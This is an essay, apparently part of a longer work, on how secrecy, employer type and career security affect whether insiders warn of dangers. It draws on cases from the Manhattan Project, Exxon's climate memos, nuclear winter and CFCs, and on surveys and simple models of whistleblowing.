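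The physicists did impose secrecy in 1940, after German troops overran France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication, and his committee decided which to withhold, without government involvement. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay an article that, though Turner did not realise it, described the easiest route to a bomb. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would work in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it, and never obtained enough of the rare substitute they chose.

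Secrecy usually comes before the warning, but Szilard warned people in order to bring secrecy about, so it did not stop him. The secrecy still left the public dependent on a few physicists who had good reasons to tell it nothing.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began in August 1942. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), a notable fraction of its scientists were Jewish refugees from the Nazis, so many of them had personal reasons to finish before Germany did.

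At a meeting in Berkeley that summer, Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the whole atmosphere might burn. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the project's scientific director, travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of developing reactors in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) and an official history, Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development* (1969), date the trip to the summer of 1942. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943, which fits poorly with the Berkeley meeting.

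Compton and Oppenheimer concluded that they needed to know more before anyone tested a bomb. Hans Bethe, who ran the theory division at the project's weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and judged a runaway reaction extremely unlikely. In a 1982 interview he said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". The first test took place in July 1945.

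Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified 1946 report. The air can burn only if fusion in each newly heated region releases more energy than the region loses. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they fly past nuclei, and the X-rays escape because cool air is so transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a very high rate. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered.

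The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, so they were less confident about bombs much larger than those of 1946. They also wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. They were the best evidence available on whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere, but Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made them, later said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered. Secrecy can thus leave even insiders unable to warn, because they may not know what danger their own work concerns.

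The public learned of the fear from Compton's memoir in 1956, fourteen years after the Michigan meeting, and more widely from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Buck described an interview in which Compton told her it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had reached three in a million. An article in Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations repeat his memoir almost word for word. When Buck's claims resurfaced in 1975, Bethe called them "nonsense" and wrote that ignition was simply impossible.

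A similar fear reached the German leadership in 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Speer discussed the danger with Hitler years before American newspaper readers heard of it. Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Speer told the story in a 1970 book.

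Teller's alarm was false, and the people who knew the secret handled it fairly well. Teller felt free to raise it, Oppenheimer took it to a senior colleague, and Bethe checked the calculations. Outsiders might not have done better, since many of the physicists who could have checked them were working on the bomb. But if Buck's account is right, Compton decided for everyone what chance of ending the world was acceptable, and no outsider could question the figure.

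### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and some scientists were more worried about what the United States would do with the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had already left the project in 1944, when it became clear that the Germans would not build one. He became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons after the war but said nothing publicly during it.

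Others tried to change policy from within. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, wrote a report for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, was one of the committee's seven members. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust and start a nuclear arms race, and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. Because of secrecy, its members were, as they described themselves, a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind was unaware of.

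Franck left the report for Stimson in Washington, but it did not change the decision to bomb Japanese cities. In July Szilard circulated a petition addressed to President Truman. Seventy scientists at Chicago signed a version that asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. The petition went up through the army, which ran the project, and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the Franck Report in 1946, but the government kept the petition secret for more than a decade.

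Szilard and Franck used the only legal channels they had, but both led to officials who had spent three years building the bomb. The army could slow a petition against its own plans by passing it on late. Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union, the other side in the arms race they feared. *The atomic bomb* lists breaches of the project's security among the causes of the post-war rivalry.

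After Hiroshima, scientists who had kept the bomb secret could discuss its consequences in public. Oreskes (2020), in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, names Bethe, Bohr and Philip Morrison, who had all worked on the bomb, among the physicists who spoke out about the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Of the cases here, this comes closest to an experiment on secrecy, because many of the same people held the same fears before and after August 1945 but could voice them publicly only afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because the war also ended that month, and criticism no longer seemed to help an enemy.

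Insiders still risked punishment for speaking out where the work remained secret. By 1949, Oppenheimer had turned against developing the hydrogen bomb. His opponents used this against him at a hearing in 1954, and the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, officially because of his alleged left-wing sympathies. In a secret field, this kind of retaliation also turns critics into outsiders by cutting off their access to the facts. Oreskes writes that many scientists of the period came to feel that others would see criticism of American weapons programmes as disloyal.

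### What Exxon knew and what everyone knew

Companies keep secrets too, usually through employment contracts and habit rather than the threat of prison. Exxon's scientists had begun warning their executives by 1977.

Supran and colleagues tested how good the company's forecasts were. They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers from 1982 to 2014, written or co-written by scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil. Twelve of these documents, seven internal memos and five published papers, contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, typically with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from other people's work.

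The team then compared each projection with the temperatures measured up to 2019, using two tests. The first compared the warming per decade. A good climate model can fail this test if its user misjudges how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so the second test compared the warming relative to the increase in the heat that greenhouse gases trap. A projection passed if its difference from the observations was within the statistical uncertainty.

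Between 63% and 83% of the projections passed. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which agrees with the projections that university and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007. The team also gave each projection a skill score, with 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67% to 75%, similar to those of the independent models. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years.

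In public, the company emphasised uncertainty, disparaged climate models, promoted the myth of global cooling, and claimed not to know when warming would be measurable. It did not mention that limits on warming might leave it with oil it could not sell.

Supran and Oreskes are not neutral. They have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and in the Potsdam Institute (PIK) press release *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the work the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claims of innocence. But the projections are documented and the temperatures are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison. A more serious limit is that the team could study only documents released by the company, journalists and campaigners. Unreleased memos might contain worse forecasts.

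The study also shows that Exxon's scientists knew as much as scientists elsewhere, but no more. President Johnson's science advisers described the danger of carbon dioxide in a public report in 1965, and a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1979 how much warming a doubling of the gas would cause. James Hansen of NASA testified to Congress in 1988. The first public warnings therefore came from government and university scientists, the earliest of them twelve years before the Exxon memos.

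Exxon's secrecy hid the fact that its own scientists accepted the danger of climate change, though it did not hide the danger itself. Knowing this would have been very useful to politicians in the 1990s, who heard both sides and could not easily tell whether the industry believed its own doubts. Only an insider or a leaked document could have revealed it. Journalists found the memos in 2015, some 38 years after the earliest warning.

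Public scientists were free to speak openly, but they still risked their standing among colleagues by warning of danger. Oreskes recalls colleagues criticising Hansen for being too vocal, and says that climate scientists still cite him as a cautionary tale. The scientists she and two colleagues interviewed feared losing credibility with one another more than with the public. The warning still reached Congress, whereas Exxon's memos reached only the company's managers.

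### Nuclear winter

The people who design nuclear weapons were not the first to warn of the weapons' effects on the climate, although they should have been if secrecy gives insiders exclusive knowledge.

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, had worried that nuclear explosions would damage the ozone layer. In 1982 he and the American chemist John Birks published a calculation of the smoke from forests that a nuclear war would set alight, which researchers had neglected. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), they predicted that the smoke could dim the sunlight at the surface for months. Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist at a private research firm in Los Angeles, read the article and realised that the loss of sunlight would also make the ground very cold.

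Turco worked out the effect with Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack of NASA and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Their paper, known as TTAPS after their initials, appeared in *Science* in 1983. They modelled various nuclear exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), they concluded that soot carried into the stratosphere could dramatically lower temperatures over large areas.

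Most of this group understood the science of the atmosphere but were outsiders to the weapons programme. They could work without warhead designs because they only needed to know roughly how many bombs there were, how large they were, what burns, and what smoke does to sunlight, all of which was public or could be estimated.

The weapons scientists had considered some worldwide effects. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) estimated for Los Alamos how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the world's air with radioactivity. The released copy of his ten-page report carries declassification reviews from 2024. Nuclear physicists were used to worrying about radioactivity but not about smoke.

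Scientists at Livermore, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, studied smoke and climate in response to public research. According to an account on the news site Portside, they said the article by Crutzen and Birks had prompted their work. They wrote of cooling rather than freezing, and stressed the uncertainties. They would probably not have needed the prompting if a secret study had already settled the matter. This is evidence that the weapons programmes had not brought the danger to light, but it doesn't prove that nobody in them had thought of it, because an earlier study may still be classified.

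Weapons scientists may have missed the smoke because they were isolated from researchers in other fields. Oreskes describes how military funding and secrecy turned many American sciences into what the historian Paul Edwards called "closed worlds", with little contact even with other scientists. Her example is a group of oceanographers who had worked with the US Navy for decades. In the 1990s they planned a project to measure ocean warming and failed to consider how the project would affect marine life. Whale biologists objected, and a lawsuit stopped it. Oreskes cautiously suggests that the oceanographers overlooked the problem because of their isolation. However, the open literature had no calculation of the smoke either until Crutzen and Birks published theirs, 37 years after Hiroshima.

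After the paper was published, government insiders took it seriously in private. In a February 1984 briefing published by the National Security Archive (2022), the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon, wrote of "atmospheric trauma". In 1985 a consulting firm told the agency that plans to evacuate cities might not improve people's long-term chances of survival. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* says the newspaper obtained the unreleased report through a freedom of information request. In 1988 a study by several agencies projected severe disruption to food production. As at Exxon, secrecy hid how far insiders agreed with a warning that was already public.

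The size of the effect is still in dispute. Michael MacCracken, who modelled the climate at Livermore, told Retro Report that fuller global models showed a climatic effect, but nothing like the one Sagan described. A National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that, to its knowledge, the US government had not studied the soot question extensively, as quoted by the blog Energy Skeptic.

Publishing the warning also took it to people whom classified advice to an American president would never have reached. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had himself said the research increased his concern about nuclear war. His concern mattered because a climate disaster would have struck both countries.

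### Who hears a secret warning

| Alarm | Who warned whom, and how | When the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| A chain reaction could make a bomb, by 1935 | Szilard to British officials and physicists, by secret patent and letter | February 1939, from a news agency |
| A bomb might ignite the air, 1942 | Oppenheimer to Compton, in person | 1956, from Compton's memoir |
| A surprise attack would start an arms race, June 1945 | Franck's committee to the Secretary of War, by secret report | 1946, in a journal |
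| The bomb should not fall on Japan without warning, July 1945 | Seventy scientists to the president, by a petition sent through the army | More than a decade later |
| Fossil fuels will warm the planet, 1977 | Exxon's scientists to its executives, by memo | 1965 for the danger, 2015 for the memos |
| Smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight, 1982 | Crutzen and Birks to any reader, by journal article | 1982 |

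In every secret programme in the table, somebody inside gave a warning. Legal and personal risk did not stop these insiders, but it pushed them towards warning people who already knew the secret. The public learned of most of these warnings between one and 38 years later. The delay depended on when a war ended, when a retired physicist wrote his memoirs, or when a journalist obtained the files, and had little to do with how serious the danger was.

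Secrecy therefore seems to affect who hears warnings, and when, more than whether insiders give them. It may also reduce the number of warnings, but the table would not show this because it leaves out alarms that nobody filed and insiders whose employers, like Zucker's, did not tell them what their work was for.

The effect of secrecy also depends on what is secret. When a government hides the existence of a technology, as the United States did with the atomic bomb until August 1945, only insiders can warn about it. Outsiders can often work out the danger of a technology they know exists, as Molina and Rowland did with CFCs and Crutzen and Birks did with nuclear war, but they cannot work out whether the people in charge privately agree with them.

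Secret warnings also tend to go to the people with the most invested in the technology. The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere got a careful hearing, but that danger threatened the leaders of the Manhattan Project too. The bombing of Hiroshima did not endanger Stimson, and Exxon's executives could expect most of the warming to come after they retired.

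## Do university scientists warn sooner than company scientists?

Exxon's scientists and university scientists made similar forecasts of global warming, but the public heard the warning from people outside the company. The simplest explanation is that Exxon's scientists worked for an oil company.

Few cases allow a fair comparison, because university and company scientists usually know different things. In the case of gene splicing, no company was doing it in 1971, so there were no company scientists in the field to compare with Pollack and Berg.

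### Freedom to publish and dependence on grants

A company chemist who thinks a product is dangerous usually needs the employer's permission to publish, and the employer loses money if the chemist is right. A university chemist loses nothing if sales fall and can send the same finding to a journal without asking anyone. Many professors also have tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only for a serious reason, but plenty of university researchers work on short contracts.

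However, the company often has data that a professor who is free to publish may lack. It knows what is in the product, how much it has sold, which workers handled it and what happened to the animals in its unpublished tests.

University scientists also depend on whoever pays for their research. In *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, Oreskes writes that before the Second World War American earth scientists had little money, some of it from the public through book royalties and lecture fees. After the war, federal agencies paid for much of their work, often through programmes that other scientists designed. She thinks this change weakened their sense of obligation to the public.

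Funders also influence what data exists. For her doctorate, Oreskes modelled the chemistry of an ore deposit and found surprisingly little good data on quartz and haematite, two very common minerals. The data on some rare minerals was excellent, because the US Department of Energy had studied them for nuclear waste disposal.

Scientists with no tie to a company can still trust it too readily. Oreskes writes that many doctors who had never worked for the tobacco industry accepted its assurances about safety without checking them. A university scientist can also have as much at stake in a line of research as a company has in a product. Kawaoka made his bird flu virus at a public university, and other people raised the alarm about it.

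### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

CFCs are a fairer comparison, because companies had been selling them for about forty years when two university chemists, Molina and Rowland, found the danger.

The gases seemed safe because they hardly react with anything, and that is also why they are dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for decades and slowly spread up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule. The chlorine then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

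Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can react again. Together the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. A single chlorine atom can repeat this thousands of times before another reaction removes it, so a modest amount of CFC could destroy a lot of ozone.

The chemical industry attacked Rowland for his campaign to control CFCs. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, told Congress that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but it announced that it would stop only once governments had already agreed on a treaty to limit them. We can't tell from these public reactions what the manufacturers' own chemists believed, which only internal records like the Exxon memos could show.

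The case is weaker evidence than it seems that university scientists warn sooner. The chemistry that Molina and Rowland used was available to anyone, including a chemist at DuPont. University chemists had also been free to publish for the whole forty years, but that freedom helps only once somebody has had the idea. In their defence, research on how traces of other gases affect ozone was still young in 1974.

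Rowland's university post seems to have mattered most after 1974. He spoke publicly against the industry for years, and it probably would not have kept him as an employee. He kept his professorship and shared a Nobel Prize in the 1990s. Some colleagues objected to what they called his activism and argued that the official scientific assessments of ozone should exclude him because his views might make the process look biased, although the panels sometimes included industry scientists. Rowland asked what use it was to make predictions if scientists would only "stand around and wait for them to come true".

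Oreskes had a similar experience at the University of California in the mid-2000s, after she wrote about the scientific consensus on climate change. She received hate mail and threatening calls, and a group filed complaints and tried to get her fired. The university stood by her. She argues that scientists have a duty to alert the public, so she has reason to emphasize colleagues who did so and withstood the backlash. Even so, her two examples suggest that a university can protect a scientist's job against companies and politicians, but does little about the disapproval of other scientists.

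### Three surveys of toxicologists

Surveys of toxicologists, who study poisons, allow a broader comparison, because large numbers of them work in industry, in universities and in government.

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) reports a 1988 survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The researchers spent almost a year testing questions to find ones simple enough for the public but not too crude for the experts. They asked whether the size of a dose matters, whether animal tests are a good guide to human health, whether natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, and whether pesticides had caused a set of birth defects in a region where people used them.

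The gap between employers was widest on the statement that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Two later surveys repeated the statement. For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology in 1993, and 150 replied. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) wrote to all 857 members of the British society in 1994, and 312 replied.

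| Toxicologists who agreed that a cause of cancer in animals will cause it in humans | United States, 1988 | Canada, 1993 | Britain, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 22% | 42.1% | 29.7% |
| Universities | 48.9% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Government | 52.7% | 56.4% | 35.2% |

The gap between industry and universities was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Each group in Canada had only 37 to 60 members, so the gap there could be chance, and so could the British one. But industry toxicologists were the least willing to agree in all three countries.

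Industry toxicologists did not distrust animal tests in general. The Canadian researchers also asked, without mentioning cancer, whether an animal's reaction to a chemical is a reliable guide to a human's. In Canada, 68.2% of industry toxicologists agreed that it is, against 71.7% of those in universities. In Britain, 51.7% of industry toxicologists agreed, against 36.9% of those in universities. When the question was about a test that had found cancer, agreement was 22 points lower among British industry toxicologists and two points higher among British university toxicologists. *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's shorter account of the first survey, reports a similar pattern in the United States, where industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others in animal tests generally, and less confident in tests that implicated a chemical.

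This looks like industry toxicologists doubting only the evidence that is bad for business, but they may be right to doubt a positive result. Laboratories often give animals very large doses, which can cause cancer by damaging tissue in ways that small doses would not, and 85.5% of all the British respondents agreed that such studies overestimate the risk to humans for this reason. That would not explain why university toxicologists, who presumably know about large doses too, doubted positive results less.

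In Canada, 82.3% of the public agreed with the cancer statement. University toxicologists were less likely to agree, and their views were closer to those of their industry colleagues than to the public's.

All three surveys measured judgement, the second step of the three-step test, not willingness to speak. That makes the results more troubling in one respect, because if most company toxicologists sincerely doubt the evidence that a chemical is dangerous, their employers don't need to threaten them to keep them quiet.

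### Does the employer change the scientist?

The table would look the same whether a company changes its scientists' views or attracts and hires people who were already relaxed about chemicals. Scientists' views might change through daily contact with colleagues who believe in the product, or through an interest in its success.

Some of the British answers suggest that industry attracts toxicologists who already tolerate more risk. For most of the 29 hazards that Slovic and colleagues asked about, university toxicologists were more likely than industry toxicologists to rate the risk as moderate or high. The gap exceeded 15 points for six hazards. These included prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, in which an employer might well have a stake. But they also included alcohol and suntanning, and a chemical company doesn't need its toxicologists to think suntanning is safe. People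 are more likely to bring a general tolerance of risk to a job than to learn it there.

Sex differences might also contribute a little to the gap between university and industry toxicologists. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards as riskier than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the university toxicologists but only 22.9% of those in industry. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard risky, the different proportions would add only about three points to the gap.

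The kind of work people do is harder to rule out as an explanation. In Canada the university toxicologists did more research, much of it on animals, while those in industry had more experience testing products and working with human subjects. Perhaps each group trusted the evidence it knew best. Slovic and colleagues wrote after both surveys that separating these causes would take research designed to do so.

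Oreskes' own career shows how hard it is to separate an employer's influence from other causes in a single life. She trained in mining geology partly to be sure of a job, and in the early 1980s she worked for a company developing an Australian deposit that contained uranium. Nobody she knew in the industry seriously doubted that civilian nuclear power was reasonable, and she thought it a reasonable choice for Japan, the expected customer. Protesters and hostile strangers at parties led her to read about the history of nuclear power, and she became less convinced. She also left for graduate school, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Her opinion changed at about the same time as her employer, but her reading and the accident may also have influenced it.

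A better design would question toxicologists as students and again after some years at work. Suppose that 58% of those who later joined universities agreed with the cancer statement as students, and 45% of those who later joined companies. Suppose that five years on the figures were 58% and 42%. The final gap would be 16 points, as in Canada, but 13 of them would have existed before anyone drew a salary. The influence of the employer would be the change among company recruits minus the change among university recruits:

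(42 − 45) − (58 − 58) = −3 points

The researchers would need to subtract the change among university recruits because everyone's opinions may shift with age or new evidence. They would also have to track people who left, because if worried toxicologists resign from companies, those who remain will look as though the company had reassured them.

Scientists who are forced to change jobs would provide even better evidence. When a company closes a laboratory, its staff must find other jobs whether or not their opinions have changed, so comparing their answers before and after the move would better isolate the employer's effect. Researchers could also run an experiment in which company toxicologists all read the same cancer study, but a randomly chosen half are told that the chemical is their employer's and the other half that it is a competitor's. This would test whether a stake in the product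 affects judgement, but not whether years of employment do.

If companies change people's views, a scientist who moves to a university may begin to see dangers they used to dismiss. If companies instead attract people who are not worried, laws that protect company whistleblowers will produce few warnings, because the people most inclined to worry already work elsewhere. Surveys that compare AI researchers by employer also cannot separate these two explanations.

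### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a division that did not depend on who people worked for. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), his history of how the United States learned to guide nuclear missiles, draws on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara. Nobody had fired a missile along the route it would take in a war, so engineers had to infer its accuracy from test flights elsewhere and from models.

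MacKenzie sorted people by their distance from the work that produced knowledge of missile accuracy. The engineers who designed and tested the guidance systems were fairly uncertain about accuracy because they knew what the tests left out. Programme managers and officers who were committed to the missiles but took the engineers' figures on trust were the most certain. People who were hostile to the programme, or committed to a rival such as the bomber, were the least certain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from this work, the line starts fairly high, dips in the middle to form what is called the certainty trough, and is highest at the far end.

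In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), MacKenzie argued that the relationship between closeness to a technology and confidence in it is not linear. This contradicts the common expectation that people close to a technology trust it most and people who know little about it fear it.

Whether someone is in the trough depends mainly on their commitment to a programme, not their type of employer. A guidance engineer and the manager who sells the system to the air force may work for the same contractor but be at different points on the curve. A university scientist can also be in the trough, as Berg was in 1971, when he was committed to his experiment and relied on other people's experience with SV40 to judge its safety.

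The trough also explains why it matters which knowledge a scientist produces. Powell found that the scientists who developed nanomaterials were less worried about them than toxicologists were. The developers knew the most about how to make the materials, but they were users of other people's research on the dangers.

The theory predicts that a chemical company's managers should be more confident than its toxicologists. In *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) surveyed 19 senior managers of a large British chemical company. The managers saw less risk than members of the British Toxicology Society, who saw less than the public tends to, so the order fits. But the managers' views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government, and differed from those of toxicologists in universities. The trough predicts a division inside industry, whereas the larger division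 here was between industry and the universities. The sample was small and came from one company, and the survey measured perceived risk, which is not quite the same as certainty.

The original evidence is thin too. MacKenzie derived the pattern from interviews about one secret technology, and he drew the curve as a schematic, without measurements. The reasoning also becomes circular if a researcher classes people as hostile to a programme because they doubt its claims. A fair test would group people by job before asking what they believe, and the toxicologist surveys come closer to that than the missile interviews do.

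The main challenge comes from climate science. Lahsen observed and interviewed people who build large computer models of the climate and the atmospheric scientists they work with. She found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users, because several groups in different places contribute to each model. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify a model's faults. This contradicts the left-hand side of MacKenzie's curve, where producers are supposed to know the weaknesses best. Nobody was selling these models as a company sells a chemical, so scientists can overlook faults in their own work even without a commercial employer.

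## Do career stage and job security decide who speaks?

Pollack and Mertz were both junior scientists when they acted on their worries about gene splicing, although one would expect most warnings to come from people with secure careers. Career security should matter most when scientists who have noticed a fault in their own work decide whether to tell anyone. A professor with a permanent post risks less by speaking up than a doctoral student who will soon need references.

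### The price of a warning

Suppose that an insider treats a warning as a gamble. Speaking is worthwhile if

p × q × B > C + (1 − p) × R

The left side is the good that the insider expects the warning to do. p is the chance that the danger is real, q is the chance that a warning helps, and B is the value the insider places on avoiding the harm. On the right, C is the cost of speaking, such as a lost promotion or a lawyer's bill, which the insider bears whether or not the danger is real. R is the loss from having been wrong, which the insider bears only if there was no danger, and the chance of that is 1 − p.

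Rearranging the terms gives the lowest chance of danger at which speaking is worthwhile:

p > (C + R) / (q × B + R)

The numbers in the table below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A senior scientist with a secure job and a junior scientist without one both put the chance of danger at 10% and the harm at 1,000.

| Who speaks, and how | q | C | R | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Speaks? | Speaks if p is above |
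|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, in public | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 14 | Yes | 5% |
| Junior, in public | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 58 | No | 50% |
| Junior with the senior's protection, in public | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 14 | No | 14% |
| Junior, privately to a supervisor | 0.08 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5.7 | Yes | 7% |

A junior insider would have to believe the danger was at least 50% likely before going public. Full protection would lower that threshold to 14%, but a junior who put the chance at 10% would still not speak publicly, because fewer people listen to juniors. Telling a supervisor privately does slightly less good than going public but carries very little risk, so the junior does that instead.

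Seniority raises q and lowers C and R, so a study that only compares seniors with juniors cannot show whether the seniors felt safer or expected to be heard. Seniority can also raise C, because a large salary or company shares, which many AI employees hold, give a successful insider more to lose. The formula also omits the risk of staying silent, which may be serious for someone who could face prosecution if the harm occurs.

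### Waiting for someone else

When many insiders know of a danger, each may hope that another will report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n insiders know of a danger and one warning is enough. If anyone speaks, every insider gains b, and each person who speaks loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody speaks, nobody gains anything.

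An insider who speaks gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 speaks. Let s be the chance that any one insider stays silent. In the symmetric equilibrium, all the insiders have the same s and none of them would do better by changing it. That requires the two choices to be worth the same:

b − c = b × (1 − s^(n−1))

So s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that all n stay silent is s^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If a person loses a fifth as much by speaking as they gain from it, c/b is 0.2, which gives the following results.

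| Insiders who know | Chance that a given insider speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Each additional insider makes the others less likely to speak, so the chance that anyone speaks falls slightly. A danger known to a hundred engineers is about five times as likely to go unreported as one known to two.

In other equilibria, one insider always speaks and the rest rely on that person. Nobody then worries about silence, but the insiders need some way to know whose job it is. There is some evidence that a clear role helps. Vadera, Aguilera and Caza (2009) reviewed studies of whistleblowing in *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* and found that people who see reporting as part of their job are consistently more likely to do it.

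In a simple model, the insider with the least to lose is not always the most likely to speak. Suppose there are two insiders and each gets a benefit b of 1 if either speaks. The secure one loses 0.1 by speaking and the exposed one loses 0.5. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each speaks with the probability that makes the other indifferent between speaking and staying silent. The secure one then speaks 50% of the time and the exposed one 90%. People probably don't behave like this, and the two would more likely settle on the secure one as the volunteer. But the example shows how a secure person can stay silent simply because someone else seems likely to speak.

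### Who reports among those who saw something

In 2010 the US government surveyed its employees about wrongdoing they had seen. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analysed the 42,020 replies. In the previous year, 3,770 respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency or obtained direct evidence of it. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act, 1,312 did not report it, and 601 told only friends, family, co-workers or some other party.

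All of them worked for the government, where legal protection is generally stronger than in companies, yet about a third did nothing. Employees were more likely to report if they cared about fairness to people outside their agency, and less likely if they cared about loyalty to the agency. These concerns predicted reporting somewhat better than organisational factors, such as whether the agency had taught its staff how to disclose wrongdoing. In the cost model, they are part of B, the value the speaker puts on the harm. The survey took place after the event, so some people may have come to see themselves as fair-minded because they had reported. A second study, of American workers recruited online, found the same association under more controlled conditions.

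Rank seems to be linked to whistleblowing more consistently than age. Vadera and colleagues' review reports that whistleblowers tend to have better job performance, more education, higher pay and higher positions than people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, although several studies found no differences. Some studies found that older employees report more, some that they report less, and others that age makes no difference. The review also cites an analysis of a 1992 survey in which federal whistleblowers described their own jobs as very secure. This is the most direct support for the career security explanation, though it does not show that security was why they spoke.

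Rank and performance may also better predict whether people say they would report wrongdoing than whether they do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people intended to report than to whether they had reported. The gap between intention and action can be large. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of people blew the whistle when they had the opportunity.

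Supervisors and co-workers may matter as much as job security. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) proposed that employees who see misconduct look to both when deciding whether to speak. The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* describes a survey in which half of the employees who had seen misconduct reported it to management. The share was 40% among those who rated either their supervisor or their co-workers as unethical, and 65% among those who rated both as highly ethical. An ethical supervisor may make an employee feel safer, which would lower C, or more hopeful that somebody will act, which would raise q, but these figures do not distinguish between the two effects.

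Stock analysts allow a fairer comparison, because several of them usually follow the same company. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who had exposed it. They could trace 20 analysts who had exposed a fraud, and half of these were in a magazine's annual ranking of the best analysts, compared with 9.8% of the 397 other analysts who covered the same companies. Dyck and colleagues infer that successful analysts blow the whistle because they have less to fear from companies, but also suggest that an analyst may need a reputation before anyone will believe the accusation. Top analysts may also be better at spotting fraud.

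### What happens to people who speak

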